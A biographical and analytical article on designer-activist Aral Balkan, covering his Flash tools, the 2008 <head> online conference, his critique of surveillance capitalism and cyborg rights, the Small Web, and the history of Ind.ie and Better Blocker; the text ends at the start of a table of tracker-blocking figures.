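# Aral Balkan: designer and activist, from Ind.ie to the Small Technology Foundation

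## Who is Aral Balkan, and what did he do before Ind.ie?

Aral Balkan is a designer and software developer who campaigns against the way large technology companies make their money. He spent much of the 2000s working with Flash, the software behind much of the web's animation at the time. He wrote programming tools for it, ran a user group and spoke at conferences, although he writes on his website only that he "dabbled in Flash". Around 2011 he was making iPhone apps and writing about design, and by 2013 he was asking who owns people's data. He then founded Ind.ie, a small organisation in Brighton that set out to build alternatives to the big platforms' products. In 2019 he and Laura Kalbag launched the Small Technology Foundation in Ireland. Balkan writes on his website that he now works on the Small Web, his proposed web of sites and apps that each belong to one person, with two pieces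 of software, Kitten and Domain.

A few terms help explain Balkan's later work. *Surveillance capitalism* is the business of collecting data on people's behaviour to predict or influence it for profit. Most online services use a *client–server* design, in which a phone or browser (the client) requests a page or a message from a company's machine (the server), and the company keeps the data. In a *peer-to-peer* design, people's devices connect directly, without a company's server holding the data in between. *Copyleft* is a kind of licence that lets anyone use and change software if they share their changes on the same terms. The *fediverse* is a network of independently run social media servers, such as Mastodon servers, whose users can follow one another. It still uses servers, but no single company owns them all.

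### Ariaware, OSFlash and SWX

Flash was both a file format and a program, the Flash Player, that ran on the user's machine. *Macromedia Flash SWF File Format, Version 8*, from the archivists' guide Sustainability of Digital Formats, describes how .swf files delivered vector graphics, especially animations, to the player over the internet. The National Archives' *Adobe Flash* emphasizes interactive multimedia applications, the use that interested Balkan. Macromedia owned Flash until Adobe bought the company in 2005.

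The fullest early account of Balkan is a 2006 speaker biography, reasons.to's *Aral Balkan*. He then ran a company called Ariaware, the London Macromedia User Group, and OSFlash.org, a community site for open-source Flash work. He had also written Arp, an open-source framework that gave developers a ready-made structure for "rich internet applications", which run inside a web page but behave like desktop software. His talk that year was framed as a memo to the head of an imaginary web company and was about management as much as code. He wrote that half or more of IT projects fail and that developers are miserable, and he proposed working in short iterations, testing with real users in each one, and reusing known design patterns. The site reused the biography word for word for his 2008 talk, so it is good evidence of his work in 2006 but may have been out of date by 2008.

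Balkan's most distinctive Flash work was SWX, a way of sending data to Flash programs in Flash's own file format. In *The Tangent*, a March 2007 post that used the project's working name, he explained that he had started it because he disliked every existing way of handling data in Flash. He thought their complexity was scaring Flash developers off building "mashups", small applications that combine data from other people's services.

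The trick is simple enough to follow without programming experience. Suppose a Flash program needs to know something that only a server can tell it. Normally the server replies in some neutral text format such as XML, and the program has to parse the reply, that is, take it apart and rebuild it as objects it can use. SWX skips that step. In *What is SWX, how does it work, and where is it going?* Balkan walks through a calculator:

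- The Flash program writes three things onto an empty object: the name of a piece of server code ("Calculator"), the function it wants ("addNumbers") and the arguments (35 and 7).
- It then calls `loadMovie()`, the ordinary Flash command for loading another Flash file, and points it at the server.
- The server runs the function, wraps the answer in a tiny Flash file that contains nothing but data, and sends it back.
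- The Flash Player opens that file as it would any other, and the number 42 is there, ready to use.

Fetching the 100 most recent photographs from the photo site Flickr took four lines of code, and Balkan had the instructions printed on business cards. He also ran a public server that let anyone reach Flickr or Twitter this way without writing server code. When he announced the first beta in *Heads up* in May 2007, he considered the software more or less feature-complete.

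Some developers questioned the need for SWX, since Flash already had an established method, Flash Remoting, and a free implementation of it in the PHP programming language, AMFPHP. A blogger who signed as seven (2007), in *SWX + amfphp = Swxamfphp = null;*, counted seven existing ways to move data in and out of Flash and reported an instant controversy among developers who used Remoting. The blogger also reported that Balkan and Patrick Mineault of AMFPHP had settled the matter by joining forces, then corrected the post because the announcement was an April Fools' joke. Mineault had seriously asked whether SWX reinvented the wheel. Balkan answered that the comparison confused a data format with a piece of software, and that his own PHP software used AMFPHP as a library. That answer is fair, but it does not show that Flash needed another format. His better, more practical arguments were that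 data that needs no parsing puts less strain on a weak processor, and that Flash Remoting did not work on Flash Lite, the version for mobile phones.

SWX got some recognition. *The Essential Guide to Open Source Flash Development*, a 2008 book with Balkan among its nine authors, included a chapter on it, *Working with SWX* (MacDonald, 2008). But when Balkan wrote his overview, the PHP version did not support Flash 9, the newer generation of the player. When he built a large project of his own on Flash 9 in 2008, he used Flash Remoting.

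### The Singularity conference, which became &lt;head&gt;

That project was Singularity, a three-day online conference for web designers and developers that Balkan announced in early 2008. It is easy to confuse with the Singularity Summit, an unrelated gathering about advanced artificial intelligence that met in San Jose on the same October weekend. According to the announcement *singularity summit 2008* (2008), the Summit's founders included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

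In *Smells like Singularity*, from July 2008, Balkan called the conference "global" rather than "online" because people would meet in person at local hubs connected by the internet. He also argued that it was better for the environment because nobody had to fly.

Balkan built the conference website on Google App Engine, a service that let developers run web applications on Google's machines. Google had announced it in April 2008, and within days Balkan released *The GAE SWF Project*, a free framework and set of lessons for Flash developers who wanted to use it. He wrote that App Engine was as if Google had asked him to describe his perfect development environment and then built it. The project's demonstration application, which took three days to build, logged people in through their Google accounts, stored their profiles in Google's database and sent their email through Google's mail service.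 He said he could live with "letting Google handle the rest". In May, in *Singularity web conference speaker spotlight*, he welcomed App Engine as the birth of the "Commodity Web", in which computing power becomes a cheap standard good. The 2008 edition of reasons.to's *Aral Balkan* lists his session "Welcome To The Cloud", which promised to take developers through building an application and putting it on Google's machines at the press of a button.

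Balkan later opposed this kind of service, but his complaints about App Engine in 2008 were about reliability. Balkan (2008), in *Google App Engine*, complained in July that he had asked Google in April to lift its usage limits for the conference site and had heard nothing. The limits were a problem because the site expected bursts of visitors. App Engine gave each application a daily allowance and tried to spread it over 24 hours, so a sudden crowd could trigger an "Over Quota" error even when most of the day's allowance was left. Outgoing email ran at about two messages a minute at peak times, and Balkan had to build a workaround that triggered the site once a minute to send the next messages in a queue. He wanted Google to let applications grow automatically and send him the bill. After he published the post, a product manager wrote to offer help.

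The trouble continued into the autumn. On 3 September Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, linked to a notice in which the organisers assured visitors that they had not renamed the conference "Over Quota". A month later, three weeks before the event, Balkan published *Why Google App Engine is broken and what Google must do to fix it*. Google had by then raised the limits for his site, but he had found others. No file or piece of data could exceed one megabyte. A new, unannounced restriction made records beyond roughly the two-thousandth of any type unreachable unless the developer had planned for it. No task could run for longer than ten seconds, which ruled out reports and backups, and the backup tool he had written had stopped working properly. He judged the platform "about 25% ready for prime time".

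Balkan does not discuss privacy in these posts. His complaint that a change on Google's side could lock developers out of their own data comes closest to his later politics, but he was asking for a better service from Google, not independence from it. He kept working with the platform, and in February 2009 Google (2009) pointed readers of its developer blog to his article on the backup tool.

In *New Singularity site*, Balkan lists three small public tools that had come out of the work by July 2008: the App Engine framework, Open Country Codes, and a service for checking European VAT numbers. The VAT service clearly grew out of selling tickets across borders. Even his accountant was wary of advising him on the tax rules, and a late change in how the site handled VAT pushed the start of ticket sales, originally due in May, back to 14 July.

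The conference took place under a new name, &lt;head&gt;, after the tag that opens the hidden first part of every web page. In *Stephanie's October Conference Tour*, Stephanie (2008), one of the speakers, attributes the change of name to a letter from lawyers. In July Balkan was working with partners on their own conference application, but the event listing, Chinwag's *&lt;head&gt; conference* (2008), names Adobe Connect Pro, a commercial product from the conference's main sponsor, as the platform.

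The conference ran from 24 to 26 October 2008. Tickets started at $99 and rose to $149. The London hub met at the headquarters of the Magic Circle, the magicians' society. In *The London hub for the &lt;head&gt; web conference*, Balkan (2008) scheduled mostly fifteen-minute talks, each followed by five minutes of conversation, with the publisher Tim O'Reilly speaking last. Other hubs met in Brighton, Manchester, San Francisco and Fribourg in Switzerland. The clocks went back in Europe that weekend, which further complicated the timetable, so Balkan provided a map that worked out local session times. *heading for the magic circle*, a preview by a collaborator who had helped him with the time zones, singles out the map for praise.

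In his report afterwards, *&lt;/head&gt;*, Balkan counted more than 70 speakers and 500 attendees. One speaker had presented from a parked car in New York. Balkan called the event the world's first virtual web conference, a claim that depends heavily on how one defines the term, and looked forward to a second edition in 2009. The reviews he quoted were glowing, but he had chosen them himself. *Virtual conferencing at HEAD conference* (2008), written on the last day by a speaker who had worked in webcasting since the 1990s, is more useful. The speaker enjoyed the event more than most physical conferences and got more and better questions through the text chat than from a stage, but had no way to see or hear the audience or to follow the chat in other sessions. Adobe's software also lacked some basic features. The post estimates that the format saved between 1,000 and 5,000 tonnes of carbon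 dioxide, which looks too high. Spread over some 570 people, that is about two to nine tonnes each, and even the lower figure assumes that nearly everyone would otherwise have taken a long-haul flight.

### Apps, Code Club and the keynote stage

By 2011 Balkan had moved from Flash to the iPhone, and from programming tools to user experience, which concerns how a product feels to use as well as whether it works. His iPhone app Feathers was for posting to Twitter. The user tapped a small bird to send a message, and the bird changed colour as the text approached Twitter's length limit. An author biography that fits that year, Smashing Magazine's *Aral Balkan*, calls the app "critically acclaimed", though such biographies usually come from their subjects. In his 2011 article *10 beautiful iPhone app user interfaces*, Balkan listed Feathers third, admitting that this was cheeky but explaining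 that his Twitter followers had nominated it. The app also had some outside support, as the designer Aarron Walter had used it as a case study.

The list shows what he valued at the time. He praised Instagram for its unobtrusive interface and for sharing a photograph with the world "with a minimum of fuss". He liked the photo app Camera+ for making it effortless to edit a picture and optionally post it to Facebook, Twitter or Flickr. He did not yet judge apps by where the pictures went after that or who profited from them.

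In the same article he said he was organising Update 2011, a conference on mobile apps in Brighton that September, as part of the Brighton Digital Festival. One speaker, Joachim Bondo, had designed a chess app and a luxury watch, and was to talk about what they had in common.

Two years later, on 26 September 2013, he gave a keynote at the Drupal conference in Prague, a meeting of the developers behind a widely used open-source system for building websites. The biography for that talk, Drupal's *Aral Balkan* (2013), lists a recent prize for his conference speaking, the Critter awards' "Voice of the Year", and a seat on the board of Code Club, a network of after-school programming clubs for children. In his current biography, he says he helped to launch an after-school coding initiative, which is presumably Code Club.

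The Prague biography is also the first to mention Codename Prometheus, a plan for open products that would combine hardware, software and services and compete with Apple for ordinary customers. Edward Snowden had disclosed the American surveillance programme PRISM that June, and the biography includes a related selling point for the plan, "you own your own data".

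## What does he argue about Big Tech, data and AI?

By 2014 Balkan had turned "you own your own data" from a selling point into a case against most of the technology industry, and he has made that case ever since. He argues that companies that give their services away make money by watching the people who use them, and that they do this whoever runs them because their income depends on it. Since most people now communicate through a handful of these companies, the companies have power over nearly everyone. He concludes that governments should restrain them and that non-commercial tools should replace them. His most unusual claim, and the one his case depends on most, is that data about a person is part of that person.

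### How free services make money

Balkan gave his talk "Free Is a Lie" at the Thinking Digital conference in Newcastle in 2014. In *Talks*, he counts it among his first talks against Silicon Valley's business model. In the abstract, *Free is a Lie*, he wrote that Google and Facebook offer free services "in exchange for the right to watch and study us". Half of the abstract is about design. He argued that open alternatives existed but most people found them too hard to use, and he wanted designers to fix that.

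He made the argument at greater length in another talk from 2014, transcribed in Small Technology Foundation's *The Camera Panopticon*. He pitched the audience an imaginary start-up, "schnail mail", that would deliver everyone's letters and parcels free forever, and people raised their hands. He then said that the company would open and read the letters to offer helpful suggestions, then reseal them. He pointed out that most of the audience already used Gmail, where algorithms read the messages. TNW's *‘Free’ is a lie* (2015) highlighted the same comparison when the site published a recording of the earlier talk.

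Balkan argued that the decision to trade some privacy for a good service affects other people too. A Gmail user also hands over every message that others send them, often without the senders' knowledge, and he compared this to second-hand smoke. *Spyware 2.0*, an undated essay from about the same time, adds that people can hardly refuse the trade, because someone who leaves Google for Yahoo, or Flickr for Instagram, only moves from one company that watches them to another.

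He called this a monopoly, which stretches the word, since these companies competed with one another and merely shared a way of making money. He treated Apple as an exception when someone in the audience at "The Camera Panopticon" brought it up, answering that it sold products and was "a very different company". But Tom May reported that at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London that same year, Balkan had named Apple with Google, Facebook and Twitter as "closed silos".

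Balkan's explanation rests on the companies' business model and does not require bad intentions. He compared Google and Facebook to Audrey II, the plant in *Little Shop of Horrors* that starts out on drops of blood and ends up eating people. A company that depends on data needs more and more of it, so it expands from services to phones and laptops, and then to internet connections, each time reaching people who had avoided the previous step. He did not always leave intentions out of it, since the talk's running joke was an insult that Mark Zuckerberg, as a student, had aimed at Facebook's first users. He also sometimes read too much into the business model. He took the price of Google's Nexus phone, half that of an iPhone, as a sign that it was a "data entry device", though Apple's large profit margins could explain much of the gap.

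He called the products of such companies "Spyware 2.0". Older spyware hid on a computer and secretly reported on its owner. The new kind works mostly in the open, behind cute doodles and cartoon dinosaurs, although he doubted that any privacy policy could list everything a company might later do with the data. By November 2015 he was using "surveillance capitalism", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term. In *The Ethical Design Manifesto*, Balkan (2015) also narrowed his criticism to tracking, which he said causes the problem, while advertising is only its most visible symptom.

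In a footnote to *In 2020 and beyond, the battle to save personhood and democracy* (2020), Balkan writes that Zuboff sees surveillance capitalism as a "rogue mutation", while he sees it as capitalism's natural development. He describes a feedback loop in which wealth pays for surveillance, surveillance gives companies the means to influence people, and that influence brings in more wealth. In the same essay, he tells readers to choose between democracy and capitalism. The feedback loop does not establish this claim, which is much larger than his claim about tracking, because a law banning tracking would break the loop and leave the rest of capitalism in place.

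### Centres, regulation and "stayups"

Balkan wanted a network with no centres, in which every machine is equal. Many critics of the large platforms want a *decentralised* internet, with many providers in place of a few, but in "The Camera Panopticon" he said that this was not enough. A decentralised network still has centres, and because large centres run more cheaply than small ones, they grow and merge until a few remain. His example was the web, which began with many independent servers and in his view had worked "exactly as designed".

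The history fits, but the design of the network cannot fully explain it. In *Spyware 2.0*, Balkan wrote that centres merge when private money funds them and nobody regulates them. Different rules and funding might therefore have produced a different web, and he asks for both.

In *Slavery 2.0 and how to avoid it* (2019) he supports regulating the big companies and breaking them up, but does not expect much from it. He complains that fines barely exceed a couple of days' revenue, and recalls a data protection conference where Facebook's speaker had just left a job at the French data protection office. In the 2020 essay he adds that regulation can reduce harm but will not by itself produce a different kind of technology. Amnesty International UK, which also attacks surveillance capitalism, is more hopeful about regulators. It cites a German decision to limit data sharing between Facebook and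 WhatsApp as a precise measure against concentrated power.

Balkan rules out venture capital as a way to fund alternatives to Big Tech. In his example, an investor backs ten start-ups, expects nine to fail, and needs the tenth to become a billion-dollar company. He says that only "people farming", his name for the surveillance business, grows that fast. This is wrong as stated, because venture capital also backed companies that sell hardware and software, such as Apple. His point that venture capitalists invest in the sale of a business is stronger, because a sale can undo whatever the founders promised. Google bought Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, in January 2014 and said it would keep Nest's customer data separate. In "The Camera Panopticon", Balkan showed a headline from that June reporting that Nest would share user information with Google.

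His alternative to the start-up is the "stayup", a small, independent non-profit that either fails quickly or lasts, and that no company can buy. He urged the European Commission to invest €5 million in ten stayups in each area that needed an ethical alternative, on condition that they built copyleft, peer-to-peer technology. In 2020 he also asked the EU for free domain names, open to anyone in the world, and a basic server for every EU citizen. Governments would pay for all this but would not build, own or control it, because he thinks a state panopticon would be even worse than a corporate one. But a government that pays for every citizen's server still has some hold over it, because it can cut the budget even if encryption hides what is on the server.

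### Cyborg rights

Balkan told his RSA audience in 2014 that people are already cyborgs, because they extend their abilities with technology. He includes anyone with a phone, whereas *The Challenge of Cyborg Rights* (Clarke, 2010) had used the term for people with prostheses and implants. Balkan calls technologies that extend a person from outside the body "explants".

He developed the idea in 2017 in *Encouraging individual sovereignty and a healthy commons*, his answer to a manifesto by Zuckerberg. P2P Foundation's *On the Necessity of Protecting our Extended Cyborg Self* reproduces the central passage. With the later essays, the argument runs as follows:

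1. People extend their minds and bodies with tools, from the spear to the smartphone.
2. The self therefore includes those tools and the data they hold. Parts of a person may be on a phone, a laptop and a server thousands of miles away.
3. Whoever owns and controls those parts owns and controls part of a person.
4. Human rights law protects the person, so it must protect the extended self as well.

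This is why the 2019 title uses the word "slavery". Balkan illustrates the argument there with Galileo, who alone knew what he saw through his telescope. If Facebook had sold him the telescope, it would have recorded everything he looked at. Balkan's Universal Declaration of Cyborg Rights is an addendum to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He does not want a separate set of "digital rights" because he expects they would be weaker.

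He worries most about what companies do with the data once they have combined it. In "The Camera Panopticon", he said that the law forbids a company to lock someone in a laboratory and study them all day, but that it can build a profile detailed enough to work as a simulation of the person, and experiment on that. In an abstract for the same talk, which Design Disaster published for a 2015 event in Bolzano, he wrote that *The Matrix* had it backwards and that simulations increasingly control the tangible world. In the 2019 essay, he points out that an accurate profile helps a company manipulate someone, and that a mistaken one might mark an innocent person as a terrorist.

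The argument depends most on its second step, which treats two different things as one. A person thinks with a phone or a private diary, whereas an advertising profile is a record that somebody else has made about that person. Galileo's telescope extended his sight, but a log kept by Facebook of what he saw would not have. If a detailed enough record were part of the person it describes, a doctor who keeps patient records would own part of every patient. It is also unclear whose self a message belongs to, since it has a sender and a recipient, as Balkan's own remark about second-hand smoke implies. In 2017 he proposed that "data about rocks" should belong to everyone and "data about people" to the individual, but this does not settle who owns a conversation.

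When he talks of simulations, Balkan also assumes that profiles work well enough to steer people. His main example in 2014 was Facebook's experiment on how cheerful or gloomy posts affected users' emotions, which found a very small effect.

Defending human rights online doesn't require a new definition of the self. ARTICLE 19's *#InternetOfRights* notes that international law already recognises that people's offline rights apply online. Amnesty bases its case against the business model on existing human rights, as Balkan did in 2014 when he cited Article 12 of the Universal Declaration, on privacy. The new definition could still be useful where existing law is weak. Balkan pointed out in the same talk that data has less legal protection once people have volunteered it to a third party. *The Privilege Against Cellphone Incrimination*, a law review article on the American right not to incriminate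 oneself, identifies at least three benefits of treating the phone as an extension of the self. The argument for the new definition is strongest for a person's own phone and files, which both points concern, and weakest for the profiles that companies compile, which are Balkan's main target.

The P2P Foundation, which promotes shared ownership of digital infrastructure, republished Balkan's 2017 essay and credited him with "a great service" for describing the alternative in terms everyone could understand. The blog post *Encouraging individual sovereignty and a healthy commons by Aral Balkan* calls the essay's wording "a bit inflammatory" but its thesis "fairly sound".

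### From the Ethical Design Manifesto to Small Technology

At the end of "The Camera Panopticon", Balkan showed a pyramid adapted from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. It had respect for human rights at the base, human effort in the middle and human experience at the top. The pyramid became the core of the Ethical Design Manifesto, which Ind.ie released in November 2015. The computer company Purism adopted the manifesto, and its policy, *Ethical Design*, describes each layer. Technology that respects rights is, among other things, peer-to-peer, encrypted and open source. Technology that respects effort is functional, convenient and reliable, and technology that respects experience is "beautiful, magical, and delightful".

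Smashing Magazine's *Ethical Design* (2018) explains that each layer rests on the one below, so a delightful app that violates human rights is still unethical. The upper layers matter because, as Balkan (2016) warned in the preface to a book on design, people will not use an inconvenient product, however well it protects their privacy.

According to the Small Technology Foundation, the manifesto evolved into its ten principles. Small Technology, its name for everyday tools that serve people rather than profits, should be personal, inclusive and easy to use. Four principles concern data and connections: private by default, zero knowledge, peer to peer and interoperable. The other three (share alike, non-commercial and non-colonial) concern how people make, fund and share the tools. The two upper layers of the pyramid have shrunk to "easy to use", with delight as something to aim for "if possible".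 The rest has become stricter, and the principles require copyleft, whereas open source was enough in 2015.

Some of the names need explaining:

- **Zero knowledge** means that the people who make or host a tool cannot read the data in it, even if they want to. Either the data never reaches their machines, or it arrives encrypted and only its owner has the key. The principle can pull against ease of use, because a host that cannot read the data cannot rescue someone who loses the key.
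- **Share alike** is the copyleft rule. Balkan's concern is that a rich company could otherwise take software built with public money, spend millions improving it and keep the improvements.
- **Non-colonial** means that people should not design for others whose lives they do not share. A team that builds for a particular group should include members of that group, and other groups should be free to adapt the result. In 2014 he had described schemes that gave poorer countries free access to Facebook and little else as "digital imperialism".
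- **Non-commercial** rules out profit as the main purpose, though not charging money. The foundation accepts hosting fees, app sales, donations and grants, but not venture capital or other investment in exchange for shares.

### The Small Web

The Small Web applies these principles to websites. In *What is the Small Web?*, Balkan (2020) contrasts it with the "Big Web", where a company keeps thousands of people on each server and takes their privacy as rent. He had already used the image of renting in an early talk, *Digital Feudalism & How to Avoid It*, where he called people who could only rent their data, devices and services "digital serfs".

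On the Small Web, everyone has a site or app at their own address. Each site or app is *single-tenant*, meaning one server runs one application for one person. Balkan treats the owner's device as the only trusted part and uses the server only for delivery. Big platforms do the reverse, trusting their own servers and distrusting the devices that connect to them. In the 2020 essay on personhood he imagines visiting jane.smith.net.eu from his own address and asking to follow her. If she accepts, they can talk privately with no company in between.

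He also distinguishes the idea from blockchains, which he dismisses as a billion copies of the same database. He thinks real decentralisation would be a billion people with a billion different databases. Balkan wants each person to have one place online and add features to it, since nobody can run a dozen separate services at home. On Mastodon in August 2021, he denied that he wanted to go back to GeoCities, the free home pages of the 1990s, or to clone Twitter and YouTube. In December 2023, he described the idea as everyone having an "instance of one", a fediverse server with a single member, on a peer-to-peer web that would exist alongside the fediverse.

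Other people use the phrase "Small Web" more loosely, for personal websites in general. *The Small Web and Science* traces it to a 2020 essay by Parimal Satyal, while Balkan wrote that August that he had been speaking about his own version for some time.

Balkan accepts that the Small Web has no economies of scale and regards this as a strength, because no company grows as the network does. The lack of scale economies also makes each person's place more expensive to run, which is one reason he wants taxes to pay for it. People would still need someone to host their servers, and hosting is cheaper in bulk. His own account of how centres merge suggests that a few large hosts could end up hosting most of the Small Web. They could not read the data if the encryption worked as planned, but they could raise prices or cut people off. The safeguards he listed in 2017 are public funding, copyleft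 licences and common technical standards, which would make it easier to change hosts.

### Artificial intelligence

Balkan's posts on AI from 2023 and 2025 are brief, and the later one does not mention AI by name. In December 2023 he criticised what he called the "Fake Intelligence folks" on Mastodon. He wrote that people are more than the sum of their neurons because human intelligence is social and bound up with having a body that will die. He argued that a summary of everything humans have produced therefore "cannot emulate the human condition", since what people reject defines them as much as what they take in. He made no claim about which tasks an AI system could perform.

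In March 2025, posting as aral, Balkan compared programming to working a lump of clay. He wrote that programmers find out what they want to make by making it, and that someone who gets a finished object from a "vending machine" knows nothing about it. Others brought up language models in the replies. Balkan advised one of these people to learn the fundamentals, which he said would stay useful whatever tools came later.

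## What did Ind.ie promise, and what did it deliver?

Ind.ie promised a private social network by the end of 2014 and a phone by the end of 2016. In August 2015 it released a very early test version (a *pre-alpha*) of the network's Mac app. It never built the phone. Its main source of sales was Better, a tracker blocker that was not in the original plan.

### From a phone to a network

By the end of 2013, Balkan's Codename Prometheus had become a plan for a smartphone, Indie Phone. On the day Balkan announced it, the software developer Ben Werdmuller praised the ambition in *A few thoughts on IndiePhone #indieweb* but asked why the project needed its own phone. To Werdmuller, independence meant running any software on any device. A failed phone could also put people off the wider idea, as the social network Diaspora arguably had. Werdmuller also asked why Balkan had needed to trademark "indie"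 for cloud services and operating systems when people had been talking about an "indie web" for years.

The team soon had its own doubts about starting with a phone. Laura Kalbag, a web designer and developer, joined half-time in June 2014 and full-time that August. Kalbag wrote in *Becoming part of Indie Phone* that the money to pay people came from the sale of the Balkan family's home in Ankara. She handled the branding, website and newsletters, and shared the product design with the rest of the team.

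In *What I'm doing now and why*, Kalbag explained that planning a crowdfunding campaign had changed the team's minds. They would have needed at least $1 million, and backers would have had to trust them for two years before seeing a phone. The phone would also have had little value without a network, and few people would switch to a system that cut them off from their friends. Kalbag's *ind.ie Project Stratosphere announcement* called a campaign for a phone two years away "not a risk worth taking". The team decided to build the network first, for the computers and phones people already owned, and leave the phone until last. This was a smaller first step, but building a new social network was still a very large job for a handful of people.

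### Pulse, Heartbeat and Waystone

Ind.ie called its planned network the Indienet. Paste, a magazine that interviewed Balkan during the campaign, described the network's three pieces of software. Pulse synced files across several devices, like Dropbox, but peer-to-peer. Heartbeat, the app people would see, would use Pulse to let them share thoughts and photos with friends. Waystone would help them find those friends.

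Pulse was Ind.ie's name for Syncthing, an existing free program whose lead developer was Jakob Borg. Balkan was writing the first version of Heartbeat himself. He explained on Syncthing's forum that the Mac app was a thin layer over a separate program, which held most of the logic and passed requests to Pulse. He hoped this would make Heartbeat easier to bring to other systems.

A forum user sketched how the network might operate, and Balkan seems to have confirmed it:

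1. Two people become friends by adding each other's devices.
2. Each shares a folder that only its owner can change.
3. Pulse copies the folder to the friend's machine whenever both are online.
4. An app displays what is in it.

The posts would then sit only on the friends' own hard drives. Another user in the same forum thread pointed out that the person who shared a photo could not take it back from a friend's laptop after a quarrel, and that a thief who stole the laptop might get the photo too. The user suggested sending a small preview and encrypting the full picture, with a key that the friend's device would fetch for each viewing and then delete. Even that would fail if someone altered the app to keep the key. Someone from the Ind.ie side replied that details about Heartbeat would come with the code.

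### The dispute over Syncthing's name

In the autumn of 2014, Borg announced that Syncthing itself would be renamed Pulse. Borg (2014), in *Introducing Pulse, and ind.ie*, wrote that Ind.ie would contribute designers and developers but have no more say over features than anyone else. The program would remain free software, no money had changed hands, and the developers could reverse the change if Ind.ie failed. Balkan, who had met Borg at a conference in Cologne and invited him to join Ind.ie's board of advisors, promised that Syncthing would remain "Jakob's baby".

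Many users disliked the new name. "Syncthing" described what the program did and was easy to find in a search engine, while "Pulse" was already the name of a news reader and other products. Balkan answered that Pulse was shorter, more memorable and less technical, and that he would rather optimise for people than for a search engine. He also wanted a family of names strong enough to eventually compete with Google and Facebook, and asked everyone to try it for a few weeks. One user replied that people would never see the engine's name while using Heartbeat, so it didn't need to fit a brand. Another feared that if Ind.ie failed, Pulse would fail too. These were good objections, and Balkan's arguments for Pulse were really about Ind.ie's brand.

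Some users distrusted Ind.ie more generally. One noticed that part of its website ran on Amazon's servers, and Balkan replied that a tiny team had to use existing infrastructure where it did not compromise anyone's privacy. He added that Ind.ie had built its own video player because Vimeo's contained trackers. A Linux user took the plan to release Heartbeat first on the Mac as a bad sign. Balkan said he had chosen the Mac because he used one himself and wanted to get the design right on a single system, with few users, before adapting it to others. He planned to adapt it to Android next.

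About a month after the first announcement, Borg (2014) cancelled the change in *Syncthing is still syncthing*. He supported Ind.ie's fight against the big companies' business model, but he cancelled because he had neither the energy nor the will to join it, and he could not have stayed out of it with Syncthing at its centre. He gave Ind.ie his blessing to develop its own copy under the name Pulse. Balkan thanked him and said that a developer named George would start full-time the next day and look first at keeping the two programs compatible. AlternativeTo's software directory entry, *Ind.ie Pulse*, lists Pulse as discontinued after Ind.ie announced the end of support.

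### The crowdfunding and the delays

The crowdfunding campaign ran until 10 December 2014 and raised over $100,000, about a tenth of the minimum the team had once thought a phone campaign would need. Kalbag wrote during the campaign that she cost Ind.ie about £28,800 a year and that the other three team members took similar pay. At that rate, the money would have covered the four of them for roughly seven months, not counting the three extra developers they hoped to hire.

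| What | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat pre-alpha | November 2014, then 10 December 2014, January 2015 and May 2015 | Ind.ie released it to the public in August 2015, for Macs only |
| Public beta | June 2015 | Heartbeat never got past the pre-alpha |
| Heartbeat for Android | After the Mac version | Ind.ie dropped it in January 2015 and offered refunds |
| Indie Phone | Late 2016 | Ind.ie never built it |

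One backer, the developer Ramesh Nair, asked for his money back on 15 May 2015. In *Why I am asking for a refund from the ind.ie project*, Nair (2015) wrote that he had expected to be using Heartbeat from 10 December, and that it became clear only after the campaign that Ind.ie had not yet built it. Balkan had told the Syncthing forum the previous autumn that he was still coding the first version, but a promised date only weeks away would have given most backers a different impression.

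Nair had also hoped to contribute to the code, which Ind.ie had not published. When he asked about this in December, Balkan replied on Twitter that Ind.ie would most likely publish it after the pre-alpha, which was meant to improve the experience quickly. Nair thought the team was taking on too much. Pulse had gone months without an update, as had Phoenix, Ind.ie's attempt at a free version of Apple's programming language Swift. Nair saw no need for Phoenix once Ind.ie had limited itself to Apple's systems. He also doubted that such a small team could produce a phone before 2017. On 13 January, Ind.ie had used Twitter to offer refunds to people who objected to the loss of the Android version, but Nair passed on the email address for refunds to anyone else who wanted to leave.

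The journalist Adam Tinworth took up the complaint in *Follow-up on the Brighton tech company quitting the UK*, blaming Ind.ie for unrealistic deadlines and its backers for unrealistic optimism. Balkan replied to Tinworth and Nair the same day, saying he would "update the pre-alpha list this week", which did not address either criticism.

Tinworth wrote because Ind.ie had just announced that it would leave Britain. The Conservatives had won the general election that month, and Small Technology Foundation's *About* gives three reasons for leaving from the party's manifesto: a new surveillance law, a referendum on leaving the EU, and a plan to scrap the Human Rights Act. Balkan and Kalbag considered these incompatible with their mission. Nair found the decision "a bit melodramatic". He accepted that a law forcing companies to put back doors in encryption would be a real problem for Ind.ie,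 but thought such a law unworkable. He also pointed out that the government could already compel people to hand over their passwords, and doubted that anyone in government would care what Ind.ie did, since it had no successful product.

Nair's remark about passwords is a weak reason to stay, because it shows that the state already had some of the power Ind.ie feared. His concern that moving country would delay Heartbeat again is more persuasive. Parliament did pass the surveillance law in 2016, and the UK voted to leave the EU that year, but the Human Rights Act was not repealed. Balkan and Kalbag moved to Sweden in 2016 and to Ireland in 2018.

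Heartbeat's public pre-alpha came out in August 2015. *Ind.ie Heartbeat for OSX*, a delighted supporter's post on Engadget, praised the app's looks and told the project's accusers to be quiet. It also linked to the published code, so Ind.ie had by then addressed one of Nair's complaints. But the post is little evidence of how well the network worked, since a supporter wrote it on release day, and Ind.ie soon concluded that the underlying technology was unsuitable for taking the project further.

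### Better Blocker

Ind.ie was now "in dire need of funds", by the foundation's own account, and spent what it had left on Better, a content blocker. The team had shrunk to Balkan and Kalbag. In their launch email, which smacrumon quoted in *Better a new content blocker for iPhone and iPad*, they said the work had taken eight months. They released the app for iPhone and iPad on 3 June 2016, and a Mac version followed.

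Better worked inside Safari, Apple's web browser, which blocked anything a web page tried to load from a company on Better's list. Many blockers copied their lists from elsewhere, but Balkan told the technology site Motherboard that he and Kalbag wanted to know what they were blocking and why. They wrote a readable entry about each tracker that included the blocking rule, and software generated the list from these entries. Kalbag (2020) explained in *The future of Better Blocker* that Balkan did most of the work on the apps while she investigated the trackers and wrote the rules.

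They based their choices on their Ethical Design principles. Small Technology Foundation's *Frequently-Asked Questions* states that Better did not block "respectful" ads, and gives those from The Deck, a small advertising network, as an example. Advertisers could not pay for an exemption. When Motherboard tried the app, several news sites that turned away visitors with ad blockers, including WIRED and Forbes, did not detect it. Better's protection against *fingerprinting*, in which a site recognises a device by its particular settings, was still limited.

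Better's *The Web, tracker free* published figures for loading each of the 5,000 most popular websites once, with and without the app:

| | Without Better | With Better | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
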